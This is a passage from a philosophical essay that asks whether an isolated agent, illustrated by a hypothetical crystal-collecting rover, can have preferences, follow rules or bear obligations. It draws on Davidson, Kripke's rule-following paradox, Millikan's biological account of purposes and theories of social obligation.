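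Jeffrey's propositions already have meanings, so Davidson still had to show how to start from uninterpreted sentences. He began with the logical words. The desirability of a logical truth is an average of the desirabilities of a sentence and its negation, so the two can't both be better than a logical truth. He showed that if the agent's preferences always follow this pattern when an unknown word joins two sentences, the word has to mean "not both". This is enough to identify the other logical words too. For example, "not s" is the same as "not both s and s". The observer can then calculate the probability and desirability of every sentence, and look for the conditions in the world that change them. If someone gives "The coffee is ready" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, a good first guess is that the sentence means the coffee is ready.

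None of this shows that an agent needs sentences, because Jeffrey's axiom is about propositions. The rover could assign numbers to rich, fair and poor days without having a word for any of them. Davidson needed sentences because he wanted to interpret speakers. To reach his conclusion about speechless creatures, he also had to argue that an agent without sentences has no propositions to rank.

### Networks of belief and fine distinctions

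The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses track of it and barks up a tree the cat did not climb. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree. Davidson doubted that we are entitled to say so, and gave two reasons.

One reason given for this view is that beliefs come in networks. To have a belief about a tree, a creature needs many other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, have leaves and don't fly away. There is no fixed list, but a creature with none of these beliefs would not be thinking about a tree. The dog can tell trees from cats, but it isn't clear how many of the other beliefs it has. The rover probably has fewer. It has a map and a count of crystals, but it may have no information about what crystals are made of, or whether they would still exist if it stopped counting them.

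The other reason is that beliefs and desires can differ in ways that behaviour without words can't show. Couto (2022) gives the example of a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the President of the United States, gets home. A person could believe that Fido's owner is home without believing that the President is, and could tell us so. Fido wags his tail in the same way whichever belief we ascribe to him. Similarly, when the rover heads for the ridge, we might say that it prefers more crystals, more products of its mirror or more glinting objects in its hopper, and its route may fit all of these equally well.

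Even human actions can be hard to interpret without speech. In one of Davidson's examples, a person pulls on both ends of a string. She might want to move the ends apart, or be struggling against herself to see which side will win. Once we learn that she wants to break the string, the action makes sense.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that this reasoning is invalid as it stands. The argument is that propositional attitudes require sentences because both have definite contents. That would follow only if nothing except language could have definite contents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for example, argued that creatures think in an inner language that they needn't be able to speak. If he was right, an animal could have precise thoughts without being able to communicate them. Roskies also doubts that all human beliefs are as definite as the argument requires.

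In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock drew a milder conclusion from Davidson's points. He agreed that a lack of language limits what an animal can think, but held that it could still have simple thoughts. On this view, Malcolm's dog could think that the cat went up there, without thinking of the tree as a maple or of the cat as a neighbour's pet.

The same could be true of preferences, since a coarse ranking is still a ranking. If nothing in the rover distinguishes crystals from glinting pebbles, it can't prefer one to the other, but it can still prefer more of whatever its camera picks out, which is enough for a utility function.

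Roskies compares speech to a test that settles a diagnosis. Sensible, predictable behaviour could still be evidence of belief and desire, just as a rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though either can occur without the other. Davidson wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who kept silent, and animals share many of the behaviours we would use to interpret her.

### The concept of belief

Davidson put most weight on a different argument, which Roskies sets out in roughly these steps:

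1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has a language.

It follows that a creature with propositional attitudes, including preferences, has a language. Few people would dispute the first step. The second rests on the fact that beliefs can be false. Davidson held that a creature believes something only if it understands that it could be wrong. In "Rational Animals" he treated surprise, by which he meant noticing that something one believed was false, as the sign of this understanding.

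Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a teaching note on the paper, illustrates the idea with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and in doing so spread its pollen. Murphy argues that the wasp makes no mistake, because it has no belief about what it is mating with. A man in a similar position could be mistaken, and could find out that he was. The rover that piles up glassy pebbles seems more like the wasp, because its engineer would call the pebbles a mistake but no part of the rover would judge them to be one.

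Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes both the second and third steps true. On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it understands that others can hold false beliefs. Most developmental psychologists think children begin to understand this at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so on this reading the second step is false. Some researchers think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third step is false instead.

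On an undemanding reading, a creature needs only to register that the world can differ from how it took the world to be. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants two toys going behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy. Roskies interprets the longer looking as surprise in infants who have no language, which would make the third step false.

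She also considers an intermediate reading, on which a creature must be able to ascribe beliefs to others as states that help explain what they do. She admits that the evidence is less clear here, and that there was no compelling evidence of this ability in animals other than humans. But she finds no argument in Davidson that having beliefs requires this ability.

The rover would easily qualify under the undemanding reading. Suppose it predicts ten crystals, counts four and lowers its estimate for the ridge. It has compared a prediction with the world and revised its estimate to fit, which is much what Roskies says the infants do. Davidson would say that the rover has only changed its dispositions. Couto quotes Davidson's remark that toilet training a child or a dog is like fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The repair makes the bathtub work better without teaching it that overflowing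 was wrong.

This is a fair point about correction, but it makes the second step harder to defend. If lowering an estimate isn't enough for having the concept of error, we need a reason to think that a creature must have that concept before it can have an estimate at all. Roskies suggests that estimates come first, because a creature would have to be able to believe things before it could have beliefs about its beliefs.

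### Triangulation

Davidson supports the third step by claiming that a creature must communicate to get the idea of an objective truth that it may be wrong about. He admitted in "Rational Animals" that he didn't know how to prove this, but said he had no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept. He offered instead an analogy with triangulation, in which a surveyor locates an object by taking bearings on it from both ends of a baseline.

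The analogy concerns what a thought is about. When the rover's camera registers a crystal, light reflects off the crystal and strikes a sensor, which changes a number in memory. The crystal, the light and the sensor all help cause the rover's response, and nothing so far makes the response about the crystal rather than the light or the sensor. Davidson's answer adds a second creature, which responds both to the same crystal and to the first creature's response. The two chains of causes meet at the crystal, so the responses are about the crystal.

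A second creature also makes mistakes visible. In Murphy's example, two monkeys scream and climb a tree whenever they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, so the other can observe a wrong response. A monkey on its own might respond wrongly and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view it couldn't think that it had made a mistake.

Davidson didn't claim that such monkeys already have thoughts. Two creatures can respond differently because one is wrong or because they sort things differently, and he held that we can't tell which from agreement alone. If the child who called a bull a cow also learns the word "udder", we can begin to tell which is true of her, since we can see whether she expects a bull to have one. Davidson thought the decisive step was learning to explain errors, by saying things like "That looks green" or "I thought it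 was an oasis".

Roskies objects that triangulation doesn't seem to require speech, since two creatures could respond to each other and to an object by acting together. Roskies also objects that a creature must already recognise another as part of the world outside itself before it can use the other to discover that such a world exists. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, likewise concludes that this appeal to triangulation gives "minimal help" with the problem it is meant to solve.

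A lone agent could also triangulate by itself, as a surveyor without an assistant does by walking from one end of the baseline to the other. The rover can photograph a crystal from two places, or photograph it and then weigh it, and the causal chains meet at the crystal without a second creature. Davidson could answer that this doesn't give the rover the idea of a mistake. But his argument would then depend on the claim that the rover needs that idea, and triangulation would no longer explain why an agent needs company for its thoughts to be about something.

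Company wouldn't necessarily correct the rover's mistakes, either, because two rovers with the same faulty camera would agree about every pebble. Davidson accepted that creatures can triangulate only if they are very much alike and sort things in the same way.

Davidson had a further reason for doubting that we could settle the matter by opening up the controller. Two patches of skin can be exactly alike although only one is sunburnt, because sunburn has to be caused by the sun. Davidson thought that what a thought is about similarly depends on its history, so a machine's program might represent an end without the machine having that end. This is a reason to doubt that a rover straight from the factory, which has never seen a crystal, has the end of making crystals. The same doubt doesn't apply to a rover that has been making them for years, unless the history has to include other agents,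 and the sunburn example gives no reason to think so.

### Denial or doubt

Couto thinks most readers have misunderstood Davidson's conclusion. On her reading, he showed only that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks. We may ascribe beliefs to a dog because this helps us predict what it will do, but that doesn't establish that the dog literally has them, since we could also explain its behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

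Several of Davidson's remarks support her. He wrote that his considerations suggest "only that there probably can't be much thought without language". When he discussed monkeys that cry out at danger, he said he wasn't arguing that they lack intentions or beliefs. But he also wrote in "Thought and Talk" that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another, which sounds like a denial that animals without language have thoughts.

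Couto raises a serious difficulty for her own reading of Davidson. He thought that more than one interpretation always fits the evidence, even when the creature can talk. If having several possible interpretations is a reason to doubt that Fido has beliefs, it seems to be a reason to doubt that anyone does. She answers that, for Davidson, "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing the same events, and he wasn't asking about objects inside a creature's head. On this view, language is what allows us to judge a creature by standards of reason. She concedes that this may not fully meet the objection.

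Her reading also fits awkwardly with Davidson's general approach, on which a creature has attitudes because someone could interpret it as having them. Roskies notes that, on such a view, what a creature believes cannot differ from our best judgement of what it believes. It is then hard to see how Fido could have beliefs that nobody could be justified in ascribing to him. If Davidson kept to this approach, he had to either deny that Fido has beliefs or accept that behaviour can justify ascribing them. If he allowed that there could be a hidden fact about what Fido believes, his arguments do not settle whether the rover has preferences.

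### Choosing without words

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez took a middle position in *Thinking without Words* (2003). He held that animals and infants can represent their surroundings, expect certain results from certain actions, and choose actions for those results. In his view, they can therefore have beliefs and desires and act on them for reasons, but they can't think about their own thoughts.

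Bermúdez argued that a creature can think about a thought only if the thought is expressed in a sentence of a public language. To ask whether a belief is justified, or whether it follows from another, the thinker has to hold the belief in mind in a form that shows its logical structure. A mental picture of a cat in a tree doesn't show whether the thought is that the cat is in the tree, that the tree has a cat in it, or that something is in the tree. An inner language of the kind Fodor proposed would have the right structure, but the creature couldn't attend to it.

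Bermúdez agreed with Davidson that thinking about beliefs requires language, but disagreed that having beliefs requires thinking about them. The same distinction applies to preferences. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to stop wanting cigarettes. On Bermúdez's view, a creature without language can have the first kind of desire but not the second.

If he was right, the rover could prefer the ridge to the crater and have utilities that fit its choices among gambles. It could expect ten crystals and adjust when it found four. It could even have preferences about particular days. Wittgenstein doubted that a dog could expect something to happen tomorrow. The dog has no way of showing that it means tomorrow, but a rover with a clock could leave the ridge every fourth day to reach the basin when the haze clears.

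Coherence doesn't require an agent to reflect on whether it is coherent. The rover couldn't ask itself whether its preferences were good ones to have, or decide that a cycle in them was a fault, but it might still get rid of the cycle. A controller that changed its comparisons whenever they had wasted battery charge could end up with a consistent ranking, without representing its preferences as preferences.

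Bermúdez was writing about animals and infants, and his limit may be harder to defend for machines. An engineer could write a program that reads the logical sentences stored in one of McCarthy's programs, checks them for contradictions and changes them. These sentences have the structure Bermúdez required, and the machine can inspect them even though it has never spoken to anyone. He could reply that one component reading another isn't the same as an agent thinking about its own thoughts. But the difference is harder to specify in a rover than in a dog, because we can give the rover's controller access to any part of its memory.

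The philosopher Travis LaCroix argued in "The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial" (2022) that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means making an artificial system's objectives reliably match human values. His claim is about a relation between two parties, so it is compatible with a lone agent having values of its own. But if the rover's utilities came to favour pebbles, its engineer could not tell it what she had meant without language.

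## The view that being right or wrong requires a community

Suppose the rover makes crystals every day for 9,999 days, and on day 10,000 it starts filling its hopper with pebbles. Its engineer would have said it had gone wrong. That is right if its objective was to make crystals every day, but if its objective all along was to make crystals until day 10,000 and collect pebbles from then on, it is doing what it should. A fixed objective seems to set a standard that the rover can fail to meet, but only if something makes the rover's objective the first of these and not the second. Coherence can't settle which objective it has, because a utility function can value crystals on some dates and pebbles on others.

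Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem about people in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 seems to be following a rule, but Wittgenstein pointed out that any continuation can be made to fit some rule. Saul Kripke turned these remarks into an argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), without endorsing it. Many philosophers have concluded from it that a performance can be right or wrong only in a community. If they are correct, nothing the rover does on day 10,000 could be a mistake.

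### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example is addition. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers but asks what makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". He allows her a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't point to a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that there isn't one. The fact would also have to show why she ought to answer 125, since predicting that she will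 give that answer doesn't make it correct.

She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two piles of marbles and counting them all together. The sceptic will say that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting for small piles and 5 for large ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction she cites in the same way. A feeling or a mental picture doesn't help, because she could apply it in more than one way. The greater simplicity of plus doesn't help either, because simplicity can be a reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, but the sceptic wants to know what fact the two hypotheses are about.

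The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) notes that the argument applies to beliefs and desires as well as words, since it relies only on their having contents. It therefore also applies to an agent without language. If nothing makes it true that the woman meant plus, it is hard to see what could make it true that the rover's objective is crystals.

### The rover on day 10,000

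On day 9,000, the rover's record fits both objectives perfectly. Another 999 days of crystals would still fit both.

The rover's dispositions, meaning what it would do in various circumstances, cover more than what it has done so far. Suppose its day counter has only four digits. After day 9,999 the counter will jam at 0000, the setting the engineers once used for practice runs in which the rover picked up pebbles. So on day 9,000 the rover is already disposed to collect pebbles from day 10,000 onward. If its dispositions fix its objective, then its objective includes collecting those pebbles, and doing so will not be a mistake.

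Kripke thought this was the problem with appealing to dispositions. People are disposed to get some sums wrong, and if their dispositions determined what they meant, each error would be the right answer to some other problem. Dispositions also don't cover every case, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add. Even with a working counter, the rover would wear out long before day 100,000, so its dispositions don't distinguish making crystals from making crystals until day 100,000.

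Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, thinks dispositions can explain more than Kripke allowed. A glass is brittle even if it could never survive the trip to Alpha Centauri to be struck there. Similarly, we can ask what answer a person would reach by repeating a procedure she is disposed to use, even if she would never repeat it often enough to reach it. People are also disposed to check their answers and withdraw some of them. If the rover weighs each load at dusk and tips out anything too heavy to be a crystal, it has a disposition of this kind, and a pebble in the hopper is an error by its own check. But the jammed counter might also switch off the weighing.

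Blackburn also argues that someone with a bent rule such as quus will usually differ from someone with the ordinary rule even before the bend. His example is a bricklayer told to add bricks to a stack two at a time, who takes this to mean two up to 1,000 and four after that. If he can't carry four bricks, he may well complain to the foreman on the first morning. Similarly, if the rover plans a month ahead and its objective includes pebbles from day 10,000, it should be driving towards a pebble field by about day 9,970. The rover with the faulty counter makes no such preparations, which is good evidence that its plans don't include pebbles, although a sceptic could invent a rule that bends for planning as well. Blackburn accepts that dispositions can at most pick out which function someone means, without explaining what it is to be faithful to that function.

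Opening up the rover would show us the four-digit counter, but not whether the jam was a fault. A second engineer who did want pebbles from day 10,000 might have chosen the same counter as a simple switch, and her rover could be identical to the first. Blackburn describes two physically identical calculators that depart from addition, one because of a hardware mistake and the other because its designer wanted it to. Kripke held that whether an event in a machine is a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. For machines at least, the standard seems to come from outside the machine.

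### Agreement with other people

Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". The solution he found in Wittgenstein is sceptical because it keeps the claim that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. Instead, it gives conditions under which people are entitled to say that she does. Azzouni (2009) sets out these conditions in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*. She may say that she means addition if she is confident that she can answer new problems, subject to correction by others. Other people may say it of her if her answers agree with theirs often enough. If she answered 5 to 68 + 57 and couldn't see anything wrong with it, they would stop saying it.

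If we consider an agent apart from any community, we can judge her answers only by her own confidence in them. Any answer that seemed right to her would count as right, so there would be no point in calling it right.

The philosopher Martin Kusch gives this idea a stronger form in *Normativity and Community*, a chapter of his 2002 book. He argues that socially isolated individuals can't generate rules, norms or standards of correctness, because a standard requires a difference between what seems right and what is right. Suppose he makes it a rule to go running every morning. One morning he has a hangover, and on another the Olympics are on television. If he alone decides whether the rule applies on those days, his decision settles what the rule is. If he shares the rule with his wife, she can object, and he may turn out to be wrong.

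A resolution to go running is vague, which makes the example easier for Kusch than it should be. He claims the same is true of solving a Rubik's cube alone, where the aim is to get a single colour on each face. He points out that the player would still have to decide how many moves to allow and whether to look up advice. But a player who leaves those matters open still hasn't got a single colour on each face if one face is half red and half blue. To conclude that even this is up to the player, Kusch has to rely on the general argument about plus and quus, but that argument may apply to couples too.

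### Crusoe with and without an upbringing

The dispute about isolated individuals is older than Kripke's book. At a 1954 symposium on whether there can be a private language, A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated both words for private sensations and the case of a person who has nobody to talk to. Ayer imagined a Robinson Crusoe left on his island as an infant and raised by an animal. He thought that this Crusoe could make up names for the birds and plants, and could sometimes misidentify a bird with nobody there to correct him. Ayer argued that company wouldn't free Crusoe from relying on his own judgement, because he would still have to recognise what other people were telling him.

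Rhees replied that the infant Crusoe might make the same noise whenever he saw the same kind of bird, but that such a regularity isn't a rule. In his view, having a language means taking part in a way of life with others. Defoe's Crusoe could go on using English because he had learned it among people who spoke it. According to *Solitary rule-following* (1992), philosophers still disagreed about whether a lifelong isolate could follow a rule, as sharply as they had more than thirty years before.

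Kripke wrote that anyone who describes Crusoe as a rule-follower is "taking him into our community" and judging him by our tests. He denied only that we can say an individual considered in isolation follows rules, even one who lives in a crowd. Kusch finds the idea of taking Crusoe into our community incoherent, because we check whether someone is following a rule by asking him to explain himself, and nobody can question a man who has never met anyone.

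Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker objected to Kripke from the other side. They argued that Crusoe could invent rules quite unlike ours, and that we could work out what they were from his behaviour without asking whether most English speakers would do the same. The following table is based on part of Kusch's classification of such views:

| To follow a rule, an agent must | Crusoe raised in society | Crusoe alone since birth |
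|---|---|---|
| Belong now to a group whose other members follow the same rule (Kusch) | Only if his years alone count as a long gap between meetings | No |
| Have belonged at some time to a group that followed rules | Yes | No |
| Behave as an existing group does when following the same rule (Kripke) | Yes, if his behaviour matches | Yes, if his behaviour matches |
| Behave in some respects as an existing group does when following some rule or other (Baker and Hacker) | Yes, if his behaviour matches | Yes, if his behaviour matches |

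The rover belongs in the last column. Most communitarians accept the second condition, so they would say that the rover can't follow a rule. But under Kripke's condition, an observer with a telescope could say that it does.

The first condition also has strange results for people who grew up in society. Colin McGinn imagined that everyone else dies one night while you are asleep. You would apparently wake up still able to add, but Kusch's view implies that you couldn't follow the rule for addition once you no longer belonged to a group. Kusch replies that McGinn is only restating the individualist's position. That is a fair reply to an argument meant to convince communitarians, but anyone who hasn't taken a side can reasonably count the example against Kusch's view.

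Blackburn doubts that taking Crusoe into our community makes any difference. When we think about a tree on an uninhabited island, we use our own concepts, but the tree would be there whatever we thought. Likewise, if Crusoe has a technique for doing something, he has it whether or not anyone is thinking about him.

### Whole communities can be wrong

Blackburn's main objection is that the sceptic's argument works equally well against a community. All the people who have ever lived have done only a finite number of sums, and some numbers are too big for them to add even together. So their past use and their dispositions fit some version of quus, just as the woman's did. If this leaves her meaning undetermined, it should leave theirs undetermined too. Kripke noted that a theory based on a community's dispositions would face at least some of the objections he had raised against one based on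 an individual's.

Agreement could still provide a standard if being right just meant agreeing. Blackburn compares this with an orchestra that has no score. If most of the players are playing notes from a C major chord, someone who plays C sharp is wrong by the group's standard. Sums are different, because if everyone else suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who went on saying 125 would still be right. Azzouni similarly points out that any account of counting has to allow for a whole community getting the answer wrong.

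Kusch borrows a reply from Donna Summerfield, who accepts that there may be no difference between what seems right to the whole community and what is right. She argues that it is enough if, for each member, what seems right to that member can differ from what others accept. This explains how one person can be mistaken, but it does not answer Blackburn's last example, in which one person is right and everyone else is wrong.

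Blackburn thinks that if a community can go on despite the sceptic by treating its members as following the same rule, an individual can too. He suggests that a person's earlier and later selves are related in the same way as members of a community, so she can treat them as agreeing. Kusch replies with Michael Esfeld's argument that people who disagree can put pressure on each other until they agree, but a person's past self can't respond, so her present view always wins.

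A person does differ from a group in this way, but a machine need not be like a person in this respect. The rover could have one module that selects objects by sight and another that weighs them, each able to reject what the other accepts. When they disagreed, the rover could take a third measurement and adjust whichever module the measurement contradicted, so neither module would always override the other. Kusch could reply that modules within one agent aren't a community, or he could accept that these modules are, in which case the rover could have a community without the company of other agents.

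### Noticing one's own mistakes

Individualists have described several isolated people who seem to correct themselves. Baker and Hacker's Crusoe decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash followed by three dots. One day he notices four dots in a row, looks annoyed, rubs one out and checks the marks nearby against his original. Meredith Williams, whom Kusch quotes with approval, replies that we can't tell this correction from a change of rule. Perhaps the pattern allowed for a fourth dot, and the gesture we took for annoyance was rebellion against it.

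Williams is right that the behaviour has other possible explanations. But a sceptic could give the same explanations for two people rubbing out a dot together, or for a teacher correcting a pupil. If those explanations don't stop us from saying that the teacher is correcting a mistake, we need some other reason not to say that Crusoe is.

Azzouni tries to explain how an isolated person could discover that he should trust some of his responses more than others. His Crusoe uses "coconut" for whatever he is disposed to call a coconut. He applies the word only to coconuts when he is rested, but when he is tired he also applies it to squirrels, some of which bite him. He learns to rely on the word as he uses it when rested, because that helps him find food and avoid injury. Azzouni admits that this Crusoe can't say that his rested vocabulary fits the world better, only that he does better with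 it. But whether he does better is an objective fact that doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion.

Kusch rejects a similar case, in which an isolate goes to his store of dried fruit and finds none, because he argues that disappointment doesn't give someone the idea of correctness. Azzouni can accept this, since his Crusoe needs only to notice that he is better off. The rover raises a different problem for Azzouni, who measures success by what Crusoe wants and assumes that Crusoe wants to eat and stay alive. That standard lets the rover correct a faulty method of finding crystals, but on day 10,000 we are asking what the rover's objective is, and if it is pebbles, a hopper full of them is a success.

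In papers from 2011 onwards, Hannah Ginsborg has argued that an agent can take a response to be appropriate without first grasping a rule that it fits. For example, a child who has learned to count by twos says "42" after "40" and takes this to be what she ought to say next, although she may not yet know what adding two is. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a kind of normativity more basic than rules. On her account, the child has more than a disposition to say "42", because she also takes that answer to be appropriate.

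The child doesn't need to think about other people to have this attitude, so an isolate might have it too. But it doesn't solve the rover's problem. The attitude alone doesn't make an answer right, because the child would also feel that she was answering appropriately if she had learned the series wrongly. The rover may also have no such attitude. We could add a component that marks each action as fitting or not fitting those before it, but we would then have to ask what makes its marks correct.

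### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, bases the standard for being right or wrong on an agent's history, without appealing to a community. She begins with the idea that a response is wrong when it fails to achieve a purpose. The agent can't represent every such purpose to itself, because it would then need a rule for using the representation, and another rule for using that one. So the most basic purposes must be ones that nobody has put into words or symbols. Millikan argues that they are biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood.

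Her main example is a fly. Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females. They don't steer towards the female but turn so as to meet her further along her path. Females are of much the same size and fly at about eight metres per second, so a male can calculate the turn from the image on his retina alone:

turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

Here a is the angle of the image from the centre of the male fly's view, in degrees, and v is how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. If a is 60 and v is 100, he should turn through 130°. The biologists who discovered this rule found that males follow it for dried peas and flying blocks of wood as well as for females. A fly is very unlikely to have any inner statement of the rule, but the mechanism that makes him conform to it exists because conforming brought his ancestors together with females.

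Millikan then offers Kripke's sceptic a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the hoverfly rule except that the male stays where he is if the image is moving in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. If no female has ever produced such an image, both rules fit every successful chase. But the exception played no part in those successes, so the explanation doesn't need it. Similarly, if a coat keeps someone warm because it has a fur lining, it would be wrong to say that it does so because it has a fur lining in winter. The male's purpose is therefore to follow the hoverfly rule, even at speeds no hoverfly has ever encountered.

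She uses the same method to separate purposes from dispositions. Suppose that every normal male has a blind spot for images moving at those speeds, and so never reacts to them. The quoverfly rule would then describe exactly what hoverflies are disposed to do. But staying put because of a blind spot never helped an ancestor to reproduce, so every male would be failing to follow his rule when he stayed put. A blind male has no disposition to follow his rule, but it still applies to him. If a gust of wind turns a male in the right direction, he matches the rule by accident.

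A purpose can also be new. Rats have a mechanism that makes them avoid any taste that was followed by illness. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding anything that tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. If the illness actually came from an infection, avoiding soap does the rat no good. A rat could even starve because it had learned to avoid corn. So on Millikan's account, following a rule correctly isn't the same as doing what is good for the animal. She thinks people come to mean plus in a broadly similar way, through general human learning mechanisms and lessons in arithmetic, but she leaves the details to psychologists.

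Millikan distinguishes speaking a language badly from saying something false. Someone who doesn't know what his neighbours mean by a word can correct his mistake by learning from them, but this won't help someone who speaks the language perfectly and says something false. She compares the second speaker to a player who knows the rules of jackstraws but moves other straws when he tries to pick one up. Whether those straws moved doesn't depend on what anybody agrees.

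Kusch, following David Bloor, replies that right and wrong are ideas that rule-followers apply to themselves and each other. They think norms exist only where agents are aware of them, so a fact about evolution can't be a norm for the hoverfly, which knows nothing about it. This is a good reason not to say that the fly follows a rule in the way a chess player does. But a heart that stops pumping has failed at something, though it isn't aware of what it should do. A standard of correctness only has to distinguish a mistaken performance from an unusual one, and Millikan's does so even when every hoverfly makes the same mistake.

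Her account assumes that the quoverfly rule really is the hoverfly rule with an exception added, and that this doesn't just reflect how we describe it. Someone who denied that such natural groupings exist could reject her explanation, but would then have trouble saying why the coat is warm.

### Designers and training

The rover has no ancestors, but an engineer made it, and the utility function in her notebook counts only crystals on every day, including day 10,000. Her intention distinguishes her rover from the second engineer's identical one. Because of that intention, the jammed counter can still be a fault long after her death.

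A sceptic can then ask what the engineer meant by "crystals". On Kripke's solution, we can say what she meant only because she used the word among other speakers. Society would then be part of the explanation, although the rover never met any of its members. On Millikan's account, what she meant depends on her biology and experience, so an engineer who had lived alone all her life could in principle give her rover a standard too. Kusch would deny either way that the rover follows a rule, since it doesn't belong to a group. It would be more like a slow clock, which people can call wrong although it has no part in the practice of telling the time.

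Training could supply a standard in a way closer to Millikan's own examples. Suppose the engineers test a thousand controllers on a simulated planet, copy the ones that make the most crystals, introduce small random changes, and repeat this five hundred times. The final controller exists because earlier ones made crystals. A rule that switched to pebbles on day 10,000 would add nothing to this explanation, even if no test had lasted that long. So if the controller switched to pebbles, it would be failing at what it was selected for, whether or not any engineer had thought about day 10,000. But if the engineers scored controllers by counting glinting objects in the camera's pictures, they may have selected for glinting objects, and it becomes harder to say whether the objective concerns the crystals or the pictures.

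The engineers' intentions still play a part, because they chose what to count, but selection can happen without anyone choosing. Rovers could build copies of themselves out of crystals and send each copy to its own empty valley before switching it on. Those that make more crystals would leave more copies. After many generations, there would be a rover that nobody designed for its present task and that has never met another rover. By Millikan's reasoning, it would go wrong if it started collecting pebbles, as the hoverfly does when he fails to turn.

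The same reasoning implies that a rover assembled by chance, with no maker or ancestors, couldn't go wrong, even if it matched this one part for part. This is less odd than it may seem, because the two engineers' rovers were also identical, yet the jammed counter was a fault in only one of them.

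## Whether a lone agent can have obligations

The rover may have no obligation to make crystals, even if its history sets a standard of correctness by which collecting pebbles on day 10,000 is a failure. Most familiar obligations bind one person to another. If all obligations do, the lone rover has none, however consistent its preferences are.

### Promises, demands and expectations

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Making the Social World* (2010) that people create obligations such as promises and debts by collectively accepting them. One of his examples is a tribe that builds a wall around its huts. The wall crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over. The stones still keep people out, but only because people accept that they mark where one may and may not go.

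Searle thought that money and property work in the same way, and that they require language because people have to represent a thing as having a status that its physical features don't give it. A dog can see a man carry a ball over a line, but it can't see that he has scored six points unless it has some way of representing points. So the rover lacks both the language and the company that a debt requires. Defoe's Crusoe is better placed than the rover, because he still owned a plantation in Brazil while he was on his island, since people in Brazil went on treating it as his.

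This account explains the duty to repay a debt better than it explains the duty not to be cruel. If a whole tribe agreed that its members could torture strangers, most of us would think they still had a duty not to, so collective acceptance can't be the source of every obligation.

Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that having any moral obligation means being accountable to someone who is entitled to demand that you comply. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that it would be good for the pain to stop, which gives anybody nearby a reason to help. Or you could demand that he move because it is your foot. The second reason depends on your authority to make the demand, and he has to answer to you if he ignores it.

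In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab draws two conclusions from this connection between duty and blame. First, it makes no sense to blame someone for an act while admitting that she had sufficient reason to do it, so a duty must come with a reason to comply. Second, it makes no sense to blame someone who couldn't have appreciated the considerations behind the demand and acted on them. The rover couldn't do this. Even if we gave it a radio and sent it orders, its controller couldn't distinguish an order that somebody was entitled to give from any other signal.

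The rover's difficulty here comes from what it can understand rather than from its solitude. Darwall thinks an agent can also hold herself to account, as people do when they feel guilty. So on his view, a castaway who could feel guilt might have obligations even if nobody else were alive to demand anything of him.

Schmidtz (2016), in *After Solipsism*, begins by distinguishing games for one player, such as solitaire, from games for several, such as poker, in which a move also gives the other players reasons to act differently. He illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each face ten years in jail. If both keep silent, each gets nine years off, and if both testify, each gets one year off. If only one testifies, she gets all ten years off and the other gets none. A suspect gets one more year off by testifying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both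 keep silent than if both testify. When they face the choice repeatedly, each can keep silent for as long as the other does, which makes silence worthwhile for both.

The rover has no use for this strategy. Even if storms and calm days gave it the same payoffs, it would gain nothing by cooperating, because its choices wouldn't affect the weather.

Schmidtz holds that genuine moral obligations, in the social sense, are the expectations people have of one another that have helped their communities escape misery. An agent that has never met anyone can't have obligations of this kind, but Schmidtz doesn't think they are the whole of morality. He discusses Peter Singer's example of a person who walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. There is only one player, and Schmidtz still thinks that person should wade in. A lone agent might therefore have a duty to help a creature that could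 suffer, even if the creature could never make a demand or return a favour, but nothing on the rover's planet can suffer. Schmidtz also describes a personal strand of morality, which includes treating oneself with respect. That strand would apply to someone with no company.

### Duties to oneself

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can owe a duty to herself. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out the argument in three steps:

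1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
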